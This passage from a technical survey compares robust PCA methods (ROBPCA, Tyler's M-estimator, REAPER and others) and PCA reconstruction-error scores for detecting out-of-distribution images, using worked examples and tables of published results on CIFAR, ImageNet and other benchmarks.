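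maximise Σᵢ ‖Uᵀxᵢ‖₁.

This variant is aimed at foreign images. Both objectives would give ordinary PCA if they used squares, but with absolute values their solutions differ. In the 101-point example, the first objective gives a horizontal component. The second chooses the angle θ that maximises 100 cos θ + 20 sin θ, which is 11.3°, so the component tilts only partly towards the outlier.

Both problems are NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. When there are fewer images than pixel values, the number of steps in an exact algorithm for the second variant grows as 2ⁿ. In practice, people use approximate algorithms that may stop at a local optimum. As of 2018, Lerman and Maunu knew of no theorem guaranteeing that either variant finds the right subspace.

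The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) instead looks for a clean subset of the data. It searches for the h points, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, meaning they form the most compact ellipsoid. Their mean and covariance then describe the normal data. *The utility of multivariate outlier detection techniques for data quality evaluation* (Sunderland, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) found that MCD caught more errors in clinical records than principal component pursuit did. But MCD needs more observations than variables, so it can't be used on most sets of high-resolution images.

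ROBPCA, which Hubert, Rousseeuw and Vanden Branden introduced in 2005, gets around this limit in four steps.

1. Rotate the data into the subspace that the n images span. It has at most n − 1 dimensions, and the rotation loses nothing.
2. Draw lines through random pairs of images and project all the images onto each line. An image's outlyingness is its largest distance from a robust centre on any of these lines, in units of a robust spread.
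3. Keep the h least outlying images, by default about 75% of them, and use their covariance matrix to find a k-dimensional subspace.
4. Project the data onto this subspace and apply MCD there, where there are only k variables, to get the final centre, components and variances.

In the 101-point example, projecting the points onto the line through (1, 0) and (0, 20) reveals the outlier, because its projection is 400 times as far from the centre as those of the normal points. ROBPCA can withstand any outliers that fall outside the chosen subset, so its default setting protects against up to about 25% contamination. A smaller subset size h raises this limit towards 50% but makes the estimate less precise when the data are clean. ROBPCA's final variances also give a robust score distance, which outlier pursuit does not provide.

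All these image-level methods fail when every image has a few wrong values. In 2019, Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche introduced MacroPCA, which handles outlying individual values as well as outlying images. It predicts each value from correlated ones, replaces those that differ too much from the prediction, and then sets aside outlying images much as ROBPCA does. In 2024, Centofanti, Hubert and Rousseeuw replaced these steps with a single objective that gives a weight to every value and another to every image. A photograph of a face with sunglasses could then keep nearly all its influence, except for the pixels the glasses cover.

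### Robust subspace recovery

Lerman and Maunu review methods that estimate the subspace directly. Most of these build on least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of the reconstruction errors instead of the sum of their squares:

minimise Σᵢ ‖(I − UUᵀ)xᵢ‖.

Unlike the L1 variants, this method adds up the ordinary lengths of the residuals, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of axes. In the 101-point example with the centre at (0, 0), the total error is 20 for a horizontal line and 100 for a vertical one, so the horizontal line is chosen. If the lengths were squared, the totals would be 400 and 100, and the vertical line would be chosen instead. The table compares how the outlier affects four methods.

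| Method | First component | Outlier's error | Normal points' error | Effect of moving the outlier farther away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PCA | Vertical | 0 | 1 | Already vertical beyond 10 |
| L1, maximising | 11.3° from horizontal | 19.6 | 0.2 | Tilts further |
| Least absolute deviations | Horizontal | 20 | 0 | Turns vertical beyond 100 |
| Spherical PCA | Horizontal | 20 | 0 | None |

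The fast median subspace algorithm searches for this minimum by repeating weighted PCA. In each round, it weights each image by the inverse of its current reconstruction error, capping the weight when the error is near zero, and fits PCA again. Images far from the subspace therefore lose influence from round to round.

But the result depends on the starting point. If the algorithm starts from ordinary PCA in the 101-point example, the outlier lies on the vertical line and gets a very large weight, while the normal points get a weight of 1, so the line never moves. The total error at an angle θ from the horizontal is 100 sin θ + 20 cos θ, which rises from 20 to about 102 before it falls to 100 at the vertical, so the horizontal and vertical lines are both local minima. Starting from spherical PCA leads to the horizontal line, which is the correct fit.

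REAPER, another method in the review, avoids the trap by expanding the search from projection matrices UUᵀ to all symmetric matrices P whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to k. In the example, P can give the horizontal direction a weight p and the vertical direction 1 − p. The total error is then 100(1 − p) + 20p, which falls to its minimum as p increases to 1. The problem is convex, so any starting point leads to the horizontal line. However, each round takes longer because the algorithm works with full d × d matrices.

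Tyler's M-estimator refines spherical PCA. It starts with the same covariance matrix of scaled images, rescales each image by its Mahalanobis distance under the current matrix, recomputes the matrix, and repeats until the matrix converges. As in spherical PCA, an outlier's distance from the centre doesn't affect the result. The method requires at least as many images as there are pixel values in each image, unless the matrix is stabilised, for example by adding a small constant to its diagonal.

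For noise-free data, Tyler's estimator provably finds the subspace exactly if the ratio of clean images to outliers exceeds k/(d − k). With d = 3,072 and k = 100, it could withstand contamination of about 97%, whereas outlier pursuit's guarantee for the same k was 0.07%. The guarantees differ because Tyler's estimator needs the outliers to be in general position, with no group of them sharing a low-dimensional subspace, while outlier pursuit allows any outliers.

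Foreign images often share a subspace. Lerman and Maunu give faces under varying light and handwritten digits as examples, and an OOD class that leaked into the training data would behave similarly. Lerman and Maunu reduce the conditions for success to two principles: the clean images must spread across all the directions of their subspace, and the outliers must not line up too strongly along directions of their own. How much contamination a method tolerates depends on both conditions, so a single percentage is of little use without them.

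They also tested the methods on faces, which is close to near-OOD contamination. They estimated a nine-dimensional subspace from photographs of one person, drew artificial images from it, and added real photographs of other people as outliers. Each dataset had 500 images of 400 pixels, and 5% to 95% of the images were outliers. When the artificial faces varied along the nine directions as the real ones did, Tyler's estimator came closest to the true subspace, followed by the fast median subspace algorithm, a gradient method and REAPER. The median algorithm was among the fastest of these.

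Real contaminated collections may be harder, because the clean images in this test lay almost exactly in a subspace of known dimension. Most of these methods, including all the leading ones in this test, require the dimension k as an input. Principal component pursuit and outlier pursuit do not require k, but the rank they produce depends on λ when the data are noisy. For outlier pursuit, Lerman and Maunu found that the recommended λ worked poorly in their tests and used 0.8√(d/n) instead.

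### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods, including the computation each needs for n images of d pixel values and k components. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and k = 100, ndk is about 15 billion, and nd² is about 30 times as large.

| Method | Kind of outlier | Tolerated share | Cost | Scores a new image directly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Principal component pursuit | Corrupted pixels | A fixed share of pixels at random places; 10% in simulations | One singular value decomposition per round, often hundreds of rounds | Yes, with components from L; occlusions need an extra fit |
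| L1, minimising | Corrupted pixels | No known guarantee | NP-hard; approximations | Yes |
| L1, maximising | Foreign images | No known guarantee | NP-hard; approximations | Yes |
| Outlier pursuit | Foreign images of any kind | 0.74% for k = 10; 25% in simulations with random outliers | nd² per round | Yes |
| ROBPCA | Foreign images | About 25% by default, up to nearly 50% | Projections onto many lines, then MCD in k dimensions | Yes |
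| Spherical PCA | Foreign images | No guarantee of exact recovery | ndk, once | Yes |
| Fast median subspace | Foreign images | Any share below 100%, for large samples and outliers spread evenly in all directions | ndk per round | Yes |
| Tyler's M-estimator | Foreign images | 97% for k = 100 and d = 3,072, without noise and in general position | nd² + d³ per round | Yes |

Spherical PCA is a sensible first attempt when a set of photographs may include some that don't belong, because it takes little more computation than ordinary PCA. Its result can also be the starting point for the fast median subspace algorithm. If ordinary and spherical PCA give nearly the same subspace, a few extreme images are probably not distorting the fit, though a large group of moderate outliers could still distort both.

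The centre also needs a robust estimate, because the detector measures errors from it, and a contaminated mean makes those errors wrong even when the subspace is robust. A common replacement for the mean is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the images. Another option is to estimate the components from differences between pairs of images, since the centre cancels out when one image is subtracted from another. But using all pairs takes about n²d² operations, or 24 quadrillion for CIFAR-10.

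Contamination also affects the threshold. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 held-out images are outliers and have the largest errors. A threshold at the 950th smallest error then accepts 950 of the 970 ID images, or 97.9% instead of the intended 95%. With 60 outliers, the same rule accepts all 940 ID images and ten of the outliers. To avoid this, ROBPCA raises each error to the power 2/3, which makes the errors of clean data roughly normal, much as the Jackson–Mudholkar formula does. It then estimates the mean and spread of the transformed errors with MCD, so that the largest errors don't influence the threshold.

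## Does robust PCA detect unfamiliar images better?

Robust PCA changes how the detector fits the principal subspace, but the score is still a distance from that subspace. It should therefore help mainly when outliers in the fitting data would distort ordinary PCA. Published tests on images, most from 2012 to 2019, showed clear gains in some of these cases and none in others.

### Scoring a new image

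Principal component pursuit splits a matrix of images into a low-rank part L and a sparse part S. To score a new image, one can project it onto the column space of L, or add it to the matrix, repeat the decomposition and score it by its column in S. *Robust, Deep and Inductive Anomaly Detection* (Chalapathy, Menon and Chawla, 2017) treats the method as unable to score new images because it decomposes only the images it was given.

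The two approaches can rank images differently. Suppose more than 100 fitting images, each with 100 pixels, vary only in overall brightness. One new image is familiar, but something covers 20 of its pixels and makes them 100 grey levels too dark. In another, unfamiliar image, every pixel is off by 40 levels, half too bright and half too dark. The table assumes that adding either image leaves the brightness component unchanged.

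| New image | Error after projection | Sum of absolute values in S | Length of the column in S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar, partly covered | 400 | 2,000 | 447 |
| Unfamiliar | 400 | 4,000 | 400 |

Projection makes the whole reconstruction of the covered image 20 levels too dark, so even its intact pixels show an error. The decomposition puts only the covered pixels in S. The unfamiliar image then scores higher than the covered one if each image's score is the sum of the absolute values in its column of S. Chalapathy and colleagues use the squared length of the column, which reverses the order because squaring gives more weight to a few large deviations.

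Repeating the decomposition also makes an image's score depend on the other images added with it. Suppose m identical foreign images arrive together, with deviations spread evenly over all pixels and perpendicular to the ID components. By the same comparison as for watermarks, putting them in L gives a lower objective once m exceeds the number of fitting images divided by the number of pixel values per image. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 17 copies are enough, and all 17 score near zero. Projection avoids this problem and the hundreds of matrix decompositions, so it is the better default unless partly covered images are common.

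### When contamination matters

The earlier model with 72 leading directions of variance 100 and 3,000 others of variance 1 shows when a robust fit makes a difference. Suppose images from a foreign class make up a share γ of the fitting set. They vary like ID images but are shifted by a distance √D along one of the 3,000 directions. The variance along that direction rises from 1 to 1 + γ(1 − γ)D. If this puts the direction among the top k, PCA keeps it, and the detector can no longer recognise the class.

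The table compares the AUROC of ordinary PCA and spherical PCA for new images of the leaked class. Spherical PCA first scales every image to unit length. The comparison assumes a very large fitting set and a correct centre.

| Leaked class | k | PCA, clean data | PCA, contaminated data | Spherical PCA, contaminated data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% of images, D = 50,000 | 72 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
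| 1% of images, D = 500 | 100 | More than 99.9% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% of images, D = 50 | 100 | 67% | 50% | 50% |

The leaked images in the first row are extreme enough to raise the variance along their direction to 151, so that direction displaces one of the 72 proper components. Each leaked image has a squared length of about 60,200, compared with 10,200 for an ID image, so scaling removes about five sixths of its influence. The direction then drops out of the subspace.

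The leaked class in the second row is still easy to detect after a clean fit, but its images have a squared length of 10,700, so scaling reduces their influence by only 5% and the direction of the shift remains the 73rd component. Least absolute deviations also keeps this direction, because the leaked images' reconstruction errors are only 8% larger than those of ID images. With k = 72, neither ordinary nor spherical PCA would keep the direction, and the leak would do no harm. Photographs have no such clear gap between leading and trailing components, so no choice of k is equally safe for them.

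The last row shows why robust PCA does not fix the weakness on near-domain images. Even a perfect robust fit would only recover the subspace that clean data would have given, which yields an AUROC of 67%.

When the fitting data are clean, a robust fit should differ little from an ordinary one. *The φ-PCA Framework* (2025) tested this on MNIST by fitting 50 components to the images of one digit at a time. On clean images, ordinary PCA and two robust variants gave nearly identical reconstructions. Ordinary PCA's reconstructions became markedly worse as heavy-tailed noise was added to more of the images, up to 30%. In a second test, with 10% of the images corrupted, the robust reconstructions remained stable even at the strongest noise level. The noise in the first test had a scale of 300 per pixel, which exceeds the 0 to 255 range of an MNIST image, so this contamination resembles the first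 row of the table more than the other two.

### False alarms on rare images

A robust fit can make the detector worse on rare but legitimate images. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 ID photographs were taken by day and 10 by night, and that the last direction in the subspace must be one of two candidates. All the photographs vary along the first candidate with variance 1. Along the second, the day photographs all have the same value, and the night photographs lie 20 units away. The remaining directions contribute almost no error.

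The variance along the second direction is 3.96, so ordinary PCA keeps that direction and can reconstruct new night photographs. Least absolute deviations compares total absolute errors instead. Omitting the second direction gives a total error of 10 × 20 = 200, while omitting the first gives about 1,000 × 0.8 = 800, because the average absolute value of a standard normal variable is about 0.8. Least absolute deviations therefore keeps the first direction, and every new night photograph has an error of 20.

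If the threshold accepts 95% of held-out ID images, the detector flags all the night photographs and about 4% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, so the problem is visible only if the night photographs are checked separately. When the robust method identifies outliers in the fitting set, someone can review them and put the legitimate ones back. With 50,000 images and 1% flagged, there are 500 to review.

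The number of images the method marks as outliers can depend heavily on its settings. In *Anomaly Detection with Robust Deep Autoencoders*, Zhou and Paffenroth (2017) replaced the low-rank part of robust PCA with an autoencoder and kept a penalty λ on the part that holds the outliers. They mixed 4,859 images of the digit 4 with 265 images of other digits. The method marked every image as an outlier when λ was small and none when λ was large.

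They chose λ by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged images that were outliers and the share of outliers that were flagged. The best F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.37 for isolation forest, which looks for points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. But choosing λ this way requires labelled outliers. The experiment also did not test ordinary or robust PCA, so it does not show whether either would have done as well.

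### Tests on images

Some of the best evidence that robust methods find a better subspace comes from the "Faces in a Crowd" test in *Robust computation of linear models by convex relaxation* (2012). The researchers mixed 32 photographs of one person's face under different lighting with more than 400 unrelated pictures, fitted nine components by several methods, and then reconstructed 32 new photographs of the same person. Ordinary PCA reconstructed the new faces poorly. Spherical PCA, outlier pursuit and REAPER all did better, and S-REAPER, which scales the images to unit length before applying REAPER, did best.

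Two later papers repeated the test with smaller images. *Robust subspace recovery by Tyler's M-estimator* (2012) used images of 20 × 20 pixels and found that the subspace from Tyler's method was closer to the new faces than the one from S-REAPER. *Fast, Robust and Non-convex Subspace Recovery* (2014) reported that the fast median subspace algorithm also worked well, but that S-REAPER failed at higher resolution. This is surprising because the original test used much larger images of 192 × 168 pixels.

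These tests measure how well the subspace fits familiar images it was not fitted to, not how well reconstruction error separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The conditions also favoured robust methods, since over 90% of the images used for fitting were outliers and the faces lay close to a nine-dimensional subspace.

Chalapathy and colleagues compared how well the methods detect outliers. In the first two tests, they fitted each method to a dataset and used it to find the outliers in that same dataset. One dataset contained 220 handwritten ones and 11 sevens, the same mixture on which Xu and colleagues had tested outlier pursuit, and the other contained 5,000 dog images and 50 cat images from CIFAR-10. PCA and robust PCA used 64 components in both tests. In a third test, they fitted the methods to 5,000 dog images, then scored 500 new dog images and 50 cat images.

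Their own method, a robust convolutional autoencoder, adds a sparse matrix to an autoencoder. It alternates between training the network on the images minus the sparse matrix and updating that matrix by soft thresholding, as in principal component pursuit. The table gives the AUROC for each test.

| Method | Sevens among ones | Cats among dogs | New cats and dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 98.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% |
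| Robust PCA | 99.4% | 52.1% | Not tested |
| Autoencoder | 99.3% | 52.6% | 50.1% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 97.1% | 61.9% | 47.1% |
| Robust convolutional autoencoder | 99.9% | 62.6% | 55.8% |

Robust PCA helped with the digits. On average, 7.3 of its ten highest-scoring images were sevens, compared with 5.6 for ordinary PCA. The rest were ID images, so unusual ID images are a problem here too. The gain in AUROC is small and only slightly larger than its standard error.

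Robust PCA did not help with the cats, which made up 1% of the data and differ from dogs in ways that neither linear method detected. The convolutional network improved the AUROC by about nine points over the plain autoencoder, while making it robust added less than one. In the third test, the robust version gained almost nine points over the ordinary convolutional one, but the fitting data contained no cats, so resistance to leaked cats cannot explain the gain. (The paper also reports an average precision of 99% for the robust autoencoder in the second test. This is incompatible with an AUROC of 62.6% if cats are the images to be found.)

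Lai, Zou and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery Layer for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tested much heavier contamination. Their method, RSRAE, fits a robust subspace inside an autoencoder. An encoder turns each image x into a vector h, a matrix A reduces h to ten numbers, and a decoder turns these into a reconstruction x̃. Training reduces three quantities in turn:

Σ‖x − x̃‖, Σ‖h − AᵀAh‖ and ‖AAᵀ − I‖².

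The first term is the reconstruction error without squares, the second is the least-absolute-deviations objective applied to the encoded images, and the third keeps the rows of A nearly perpendicular to each other and close to length one. Lai and colleagues added the second term because a flexible autoencoder can learn to reproduce outliers as well as normal images. In their tests, removing the squares from an ordinary autoencoder's loss made little difference, but adding the subspace layer generally improved detection by a large margin.

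Each experiment treated one class as normal and mixed in images from other classes as outliers, which made up about 9% to 47% of the data. The image sets were Caltech 101 (photographs of objects), Fashion-MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. RSRAE scored best in most cases, especially with many outliers, though isolation forest did about as well on Fashion-MNIST and on network features of Tiny ImageNet.

Lai and colleagues also ran the fast median subspace algorithm, with and without scaling the images to unit length. Scaling often helped a great deal, but neither version was effective, which they attribute to the normal images not lying near a linear subspace. They did not test ordinary PCA, so the results show that robust linear methods can do poorly on photographs, but not whether they do better than PCA. No method did well on the raw pixels of Tiny ImageNet, where scores were much lower than on ResNet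 features. Lai and colleagues expect RSRAE to work like a regular autoencoder when the fitting data are clean.

### Newer methods

Recent work on robust PCA has focused on reconstruction. *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* (2026) describes established robust methods as "very strong" when the fitting data are contaminated. Its own method is instead designed to limit reconstruction error when future data differ somewhat from the fitting data.

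Luo, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Infinity-Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Principal Component Analysis*, also prepare for such differences. They choose the subspace with the smallest average squared error in the worst case, where every fitting image may move by up to a distance ρ. If rᵢ is the residual of image i, they prove that this amounts to minimising

(1/n) Σᵢ (‖rᵢ‖ + ρ)².

Expanding the square gives the ordinary PCA objective plus 2ρ times the least-absolute-deviations objective plus a constant. With ρ = 0, the method is ordinary PCA, and as ρ grows it approaches least absolute deviations. In the earlier example with 100 normal points and one outlier, the correct horizontal line has the lowest total once ρ exceeds 1.875. Luo and colleagues tested the method on image classification and portfolio selection, not on OOD detection.

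No published study appears to compare ordinary and robust PCA on a current OOD benchmark such as *OpenOOD*. A useful test would add a known share of OOD images to the fitting set, keep k and the scoring rule the same for both methods, and report false alarms for rare ID classes separately.

### Poisoned fitting data

Contamination can also be deliberate. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a PCA detector for attacks on computer networks. An attacker can add unusual traffic while the detector is being fitted, so that PCA keeps the direction of a planned attack and later reconstructs the attack with little error. *Antidote* proposes a detector based on robust PCA as a defence.

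The same attack could work on a detector fitted to images that users upload. A robust fit would limit the influence of extreme images, but the second row of the contamination table suggests that many mildly unusual images could still change the subspace. Robust fitting also does not protect against test images chosen to fool the detector, because an attacker who knows the subspace can replace an image with its reconstruction, which has an error of zero.

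## What changes when PCA is fitted to network features instead of pixels?

Two photographs of horses can differ at almost every pixel, but the last layers of a classifier give both similar feature values because training favours features that help tell the classes apart. When PCA is fitted to a good classifier's penultimate features, the main directions are therefore mostly those that separate the known classes, rather than the broad patterns of light and dark that PCA finds in the pixels of photographs.

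The error is still ‖(I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)‖, but h is the image's feature vector rather than its pixels, and μ is the mean feature vector of the ID training images.

The principal subspace can have far fewer dimensions for features than for pixels. Ndiour and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 features from the layer of a ResNet-18 nearest the output varied within only 85 of 512 dimensions. In a similar network, nine components kept about 90% of the variance, while CIFAR-10's pixels need 217 components to keep 95%. Nine is also the maximum number of dimensions that the means of ten classes can span after centring.

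Features also contain information that the classifier's output discards. The final layer computes the logits as Wᵀh + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this step turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits, so h can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without affecting any logit. Every score computed from the logits ignores such changes, as *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out, but a reconstruction error can register them. *ViM* cites an experiment that altered images so that their features changed only along these directions. The altered images looked like none of the ID classes, but the classifier remained confident.

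### Early tests on features

Ndiour and colleagues published some of the first results in 2020. They fitted PCA to features from several layers of three networks and used the reconstruction error to detect house numbers (SVHN), photographs from CIFAR-10 and shrunken scenes from LSUN. The table gives the AUROC of the reconstruction error for three layers of each network, alongside the AUROC of the classifier's confidence.

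| ID set and network | OOD set | Layer nearest the output | Second layer | Third layer | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | SVHN | 96.7% | 48.5% | 77.2% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | LSUN | 95.3% | 65.2% | 95.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | SVHN | 76.8% | 79.3% | 93.2% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | LSUN | 92.8% | 97.1% | 98.4% | 84.7% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 94.2% | 85.2% | 93.0% |
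| SVHN, ResNet-20 | LSUN | 96.0% | 94.5% | 90.1% | 92.5% |

In the layer nearest the output, reconstruction error separated photographs from house numbers regardless of which was the ID set. On pixels, swapping these two datasets reversed the scores of a deep generative model. Results depended heavily on the layer, and the best layer differed between networks. The worst result, 48.5%, came from the layer where keeping 99.5% of the variance leaves only 17 directions in which an error can appear. Ndiour and colleagues suspect that features in the earlier layers lie on curved surfaces, which a flat subspace fits badly. A nonlinear form of PCA raised the worst result from 48.5% to 92.4%.

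In a test on CIFAR-100, the method usually needed little data. Fitting it to a fifth of the training images lowered the AUROC by less than one point in most cases, but by more than five in a few. All the OOD sets came from distant domains, so the test doesn't show whether this holds for OOD images that are more like CIFAR-100.

### Long vectors and small angles

Guan, Liu and colleagues, in *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), found that PCA reconstruction error worked badly on ImageNet features. They took the penultimate features of a ResNet-50, kept 256 of the 2,048 dimensions, and compared new ImageNet images with four OOD sets: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), and Textures. The reconstruction errors of the ImageNet and OOD images overlapped heavily.

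To find out why, they split the error into two factors. A centred feature vector h − μ, its projection onto the principal subspace and the residual form a right-angled triangle. If θ is the angle between the vector and its projection, the residual is the side opposite θ, so

e = ‖h − μ‖ sin θ.

The angle θ between an image's centred feature vector and the PCA subspace tends to be smaller for ID images, because PCA fits the subspace to them. But ID images also tend to have longer centred vectors, which increases their error. Suppose an ID image has a vector of length 20 with sin θ = 0.30, and an OOD image has a vector of length 16 with sin θ = 0.375. The error is the length times sin θ, which is 6 for both images, so it does not separate them.

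Guan and colleagues compared the lengths by estimating the average of ‖h − μ‖² for each dataset. The estimate was 393 for ImageNet, 388 for Textures, 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN and 334 for Places. The ImageNet figure is a lower bound and the other four are upper bounds. They come from a model of each feature as a skewed normal distribution with variance

σ²[1 + (3 − 8/π)ε²],

where σ² is the initial estimate of the variance and ε, which lies between −1 and 1, measures the skew. The lower bound sets ε to 0, and the upper bounds set it to −1, which increases the variance by 45%.

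This correction seems unnecessary, because the ordinary sample variance is unbiased whether or not the distribution is skewed. Without the correction, the ImageNet figure stays at 393 and the OOD figures fall. The real difference in length is therefore probably larger than the published one, which strengthens the paper's conclusion.

The paper does not establish why ID vectors are longer. A likely reason is that the network learned features that respond strongly to the known classes, and an unfamiliar image activates fewer of them.

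### Dividing the error by the length

Guan and colleagues' remedy is the normalised reconstruction error,

r = e/‖h‖.

If the two vectors in the example have lengths of 25 and 20 before centring, their normalised errors are 0.24 and 0.30, so the OOD image now scores higher. Dividing the error by the length of the centred vector instead would give exactly sin θ.

On all four OOD sets, the normalised error was lower for ID images on average. The separation was still weak, though, and Guan and colleagues do not recommend using it alone. They combine it with the energy score, log Σ exp(lⱼ), where lⱼ are the logits. Despite its name, this score is high for familiar images. The combined score is

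D = (1 − r) log Σ exp(lⱼ),

and a low value marks an image as OOD. If the energy scores in the example are 12 for the ID image and 11 for the OOD image, the combined scores are 9.1 and 7.7. The ID image's lead grows from 9% to 18%.

The greater length of ID feature vectors raises their plain reconstruction error, which makes them harder to distinguish from OOD vectors. Dividing the error by the vector's length removes this effect. The energy score complements the normalised error well because longer vectors usually produce larger logits, so the difference in length helps the score separate ID from OOD images.

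The next table shows what happened when Guan and colleagues multiplied four existing scores by 1 − r. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the energy score, and BATS restricts features to their typical range. The figures are averages over the four OOD sets.

| Existing score | FPR95 alone | FPR95 combined | AUROC alone | AUROC combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | 66.95% | 62.71% | 81.99% | 84.60% |
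| Energy | 58.41% | 49.50% | 86.17% | 88.81% |
| BATS | 44.01% | 33.23% | 90.69% | 92.56% |
| ReAct | 31.43% | 18.66% | 92.95% | 95.78% |

More than half of ReAct's improvement came from Textures, where the FPR95 fell from 47.30% to 18.67%.

The benefit was less consistent on the CIFAR datasets. With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the combination raised ReAct's AUROC from 93.90% to 94.60%, but also raised its FPR95 from 25.90% to 27.49%. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 51.11% to 43.64%, but the supplement by Guan and colleagues shows large differences between the OOD sets. It fell from 43.10% to 24.80% on house numbers and from 53.31% to 35.80% on Textures, but rose from 54.40% to 60.34% on Tiny ImageNet and from 70.80% to 79.83% on a set of scenes. Tiny ImageNet is the closest of these sets to CIFAR-100, so the normalised error did not help where detection is hardest.

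On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the combined score's performance declined slowly as the number of components, k, fell, and it was still good when PCA kept only 70% of the variance. Some of this stability probably comes from the energy score, which does not depend on k.

*NECO* (2023) uses a related score that measures the part of the feature vector that PCA keeps. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives this score as ‖Uᵀh‖/‖h‖. If the normalised error also used uncentred vectors, the squares of the two ratios would add up to one, so both would rank images identically.

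*NECO* bases its score on neural collapse, a state that classifiers can approach late in training, in which the features of each class cluster around the class mean. If the average OOD feature is perpendicular to the class means, it projects to zero in the principal subspace. This holds only for the average, so the features of an individual OOD image can still lie close to the subspace.

### Scaling the features before PCA

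Another option is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the mean and the components. Fang and colleagues call this CoP, for a cosine mapping followed by PCA, because the dot product of two scaled vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. They took the idea from a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images and works much worse without this scaling. CoP resembles spherical PCA, except that spherical PCA centres the vectors before scaling them.

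In November 2026, Shen and colleagues published results for plain PCA and CoP as baselines for a new method, using a Wide-ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for each OOD set, including iSUN, another collection of scenes.

| ID set | OOD set | Plain PCA | CoP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 83.93% | 91.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 61.23% | 85.83% |
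| CIFAR-10 | iSUN | 66.36% | 91.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 66.33% | 92.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, patches | 96.27% | 95.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | **Average** | **74.82%** | **91.28%** |
| ImageNet | iNaturalist | 51.98% | 83.42% |
| ImageNet | SUN | 44.83% | 80.03% |
| ImageNet | Places | 45.15% | 73.67% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 87.79% | 98.32% |
| ImageNet | **Average** | **57.44%** | **83.86%** |

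Plain PCA did far worse than the classifier's confidence, which had an average AUROC of 90.61% on CIFAR-10 and 76.67% on ImageNet. PCA did worse than chance on the two ImageNet scene sets, which also have the shortest feature vectors in Guan and colleagues' estimates. Textures has the longest vectors of the four sets and the highest AUROC. Four datasets are not many, but we would expect this pattern if short vectors make OOD images harder to detect.

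The CoP score depends only on a feature vector's direction, not its length. The gains of 16 points on CIFAR-10 and 26 on ImageNet suggest that differences in length were hiding a good deal of useful information about direction. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because scaling also changes the subspace by stopping long vectors from dominating the variance, and Shen and colleagues do not give the number of components for either method.

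Fang and colleagues argue that plain PCA fails because a linear method cannot separate ID from OOD features, so the features first need a nonlinear mapping. This is compatible with the earlier explanation, since dividing a vector by its length is itself a nonlinear mapping. They also tested a second mapping, based on a Gaussian kernel, which improves the results further.

In the LSUN rows, the shrunken scenes are harder to detect than the patches, the reverse of the result on pixels. Ndiour and colleagues reported an AUROC of 95.3% on the shrunken scenes with a ResNet-18, compared with 66.33% here, so the same method can give very different results on two networks trained on CIFAR-10.

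### A residual measured from another origin

Many benchmarks include a variant of PCA reconstruction error called Residual, which comes from Wang and colleagues' *ViM* paper. It differs from the ordinary error in its origin. Instead of the mean feature vector, it measures from the point

o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b,

where (Wᵀ)⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that are not square. At this point all the logits are normally zero. If the rows of X are the ID feature vectors measured from o, the principal directions are the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, and the score is the length of the part of h − o outside their span.

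Moving the origin can change which directions count as principal. Suppose that, measured from o, half the ID vectors are (10, 1) and half are (10, −1). Ordinary PCA with k = 1 subtracts the mean, (10, 0), and keeps the vertical direction. Residual measures from o, so it keeps the horizontal direction, where the vectors are long but do not vary. A new vector (5, 0) then has an ordinary error of 5 and a Residual of 0, while (10, 3) has an ordinary error of 0 and a Residual of 3. Residual does not divide by length either, so longer vectors still tend to have larger scores.

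*ViM* itself turns the residual into an extra logit for an "unfamiliar" class, which combines it with the logits of the known classes.

In September 2026, Krumpl and colleagues tested Residual on ten tasks in three fields while evaluating a new detector. The table shows seven of the tasks. Each figure is the AUROC averaged over OOD sets from near, far and extreme domains, with the three groups weighted equally.

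| ID images | Residual | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.41% | 87.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | 52.10% | 78.55% |
| ImageNet | 84.23% | 77.94% |
| Tissue samples | 80.93% | 64.23% |
| Endoscopic video | 76.44% | 39.99% |
| Brain MRI | 98.84% | 69.23% |
| Food-grade inspection | 54.68% | 90.61% |

Residual was excellent on brain scans and close to chance on CIFAR-100 and one of the industrial tasks. The brain-scan result is an average over three equally weighted groups, and it includes easy cases such as handwritten digits. Even so, the near group must have scored at least 96.5%, because no group can score above 100%. The near group contains scans with stroke lesions, scans with tumours, and CT images. The lesion and tumour scans come from other collections, so part of the result may reflect differences in how the scans were made rather than the disease.

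### Why two ImageNet results differ by 27 points

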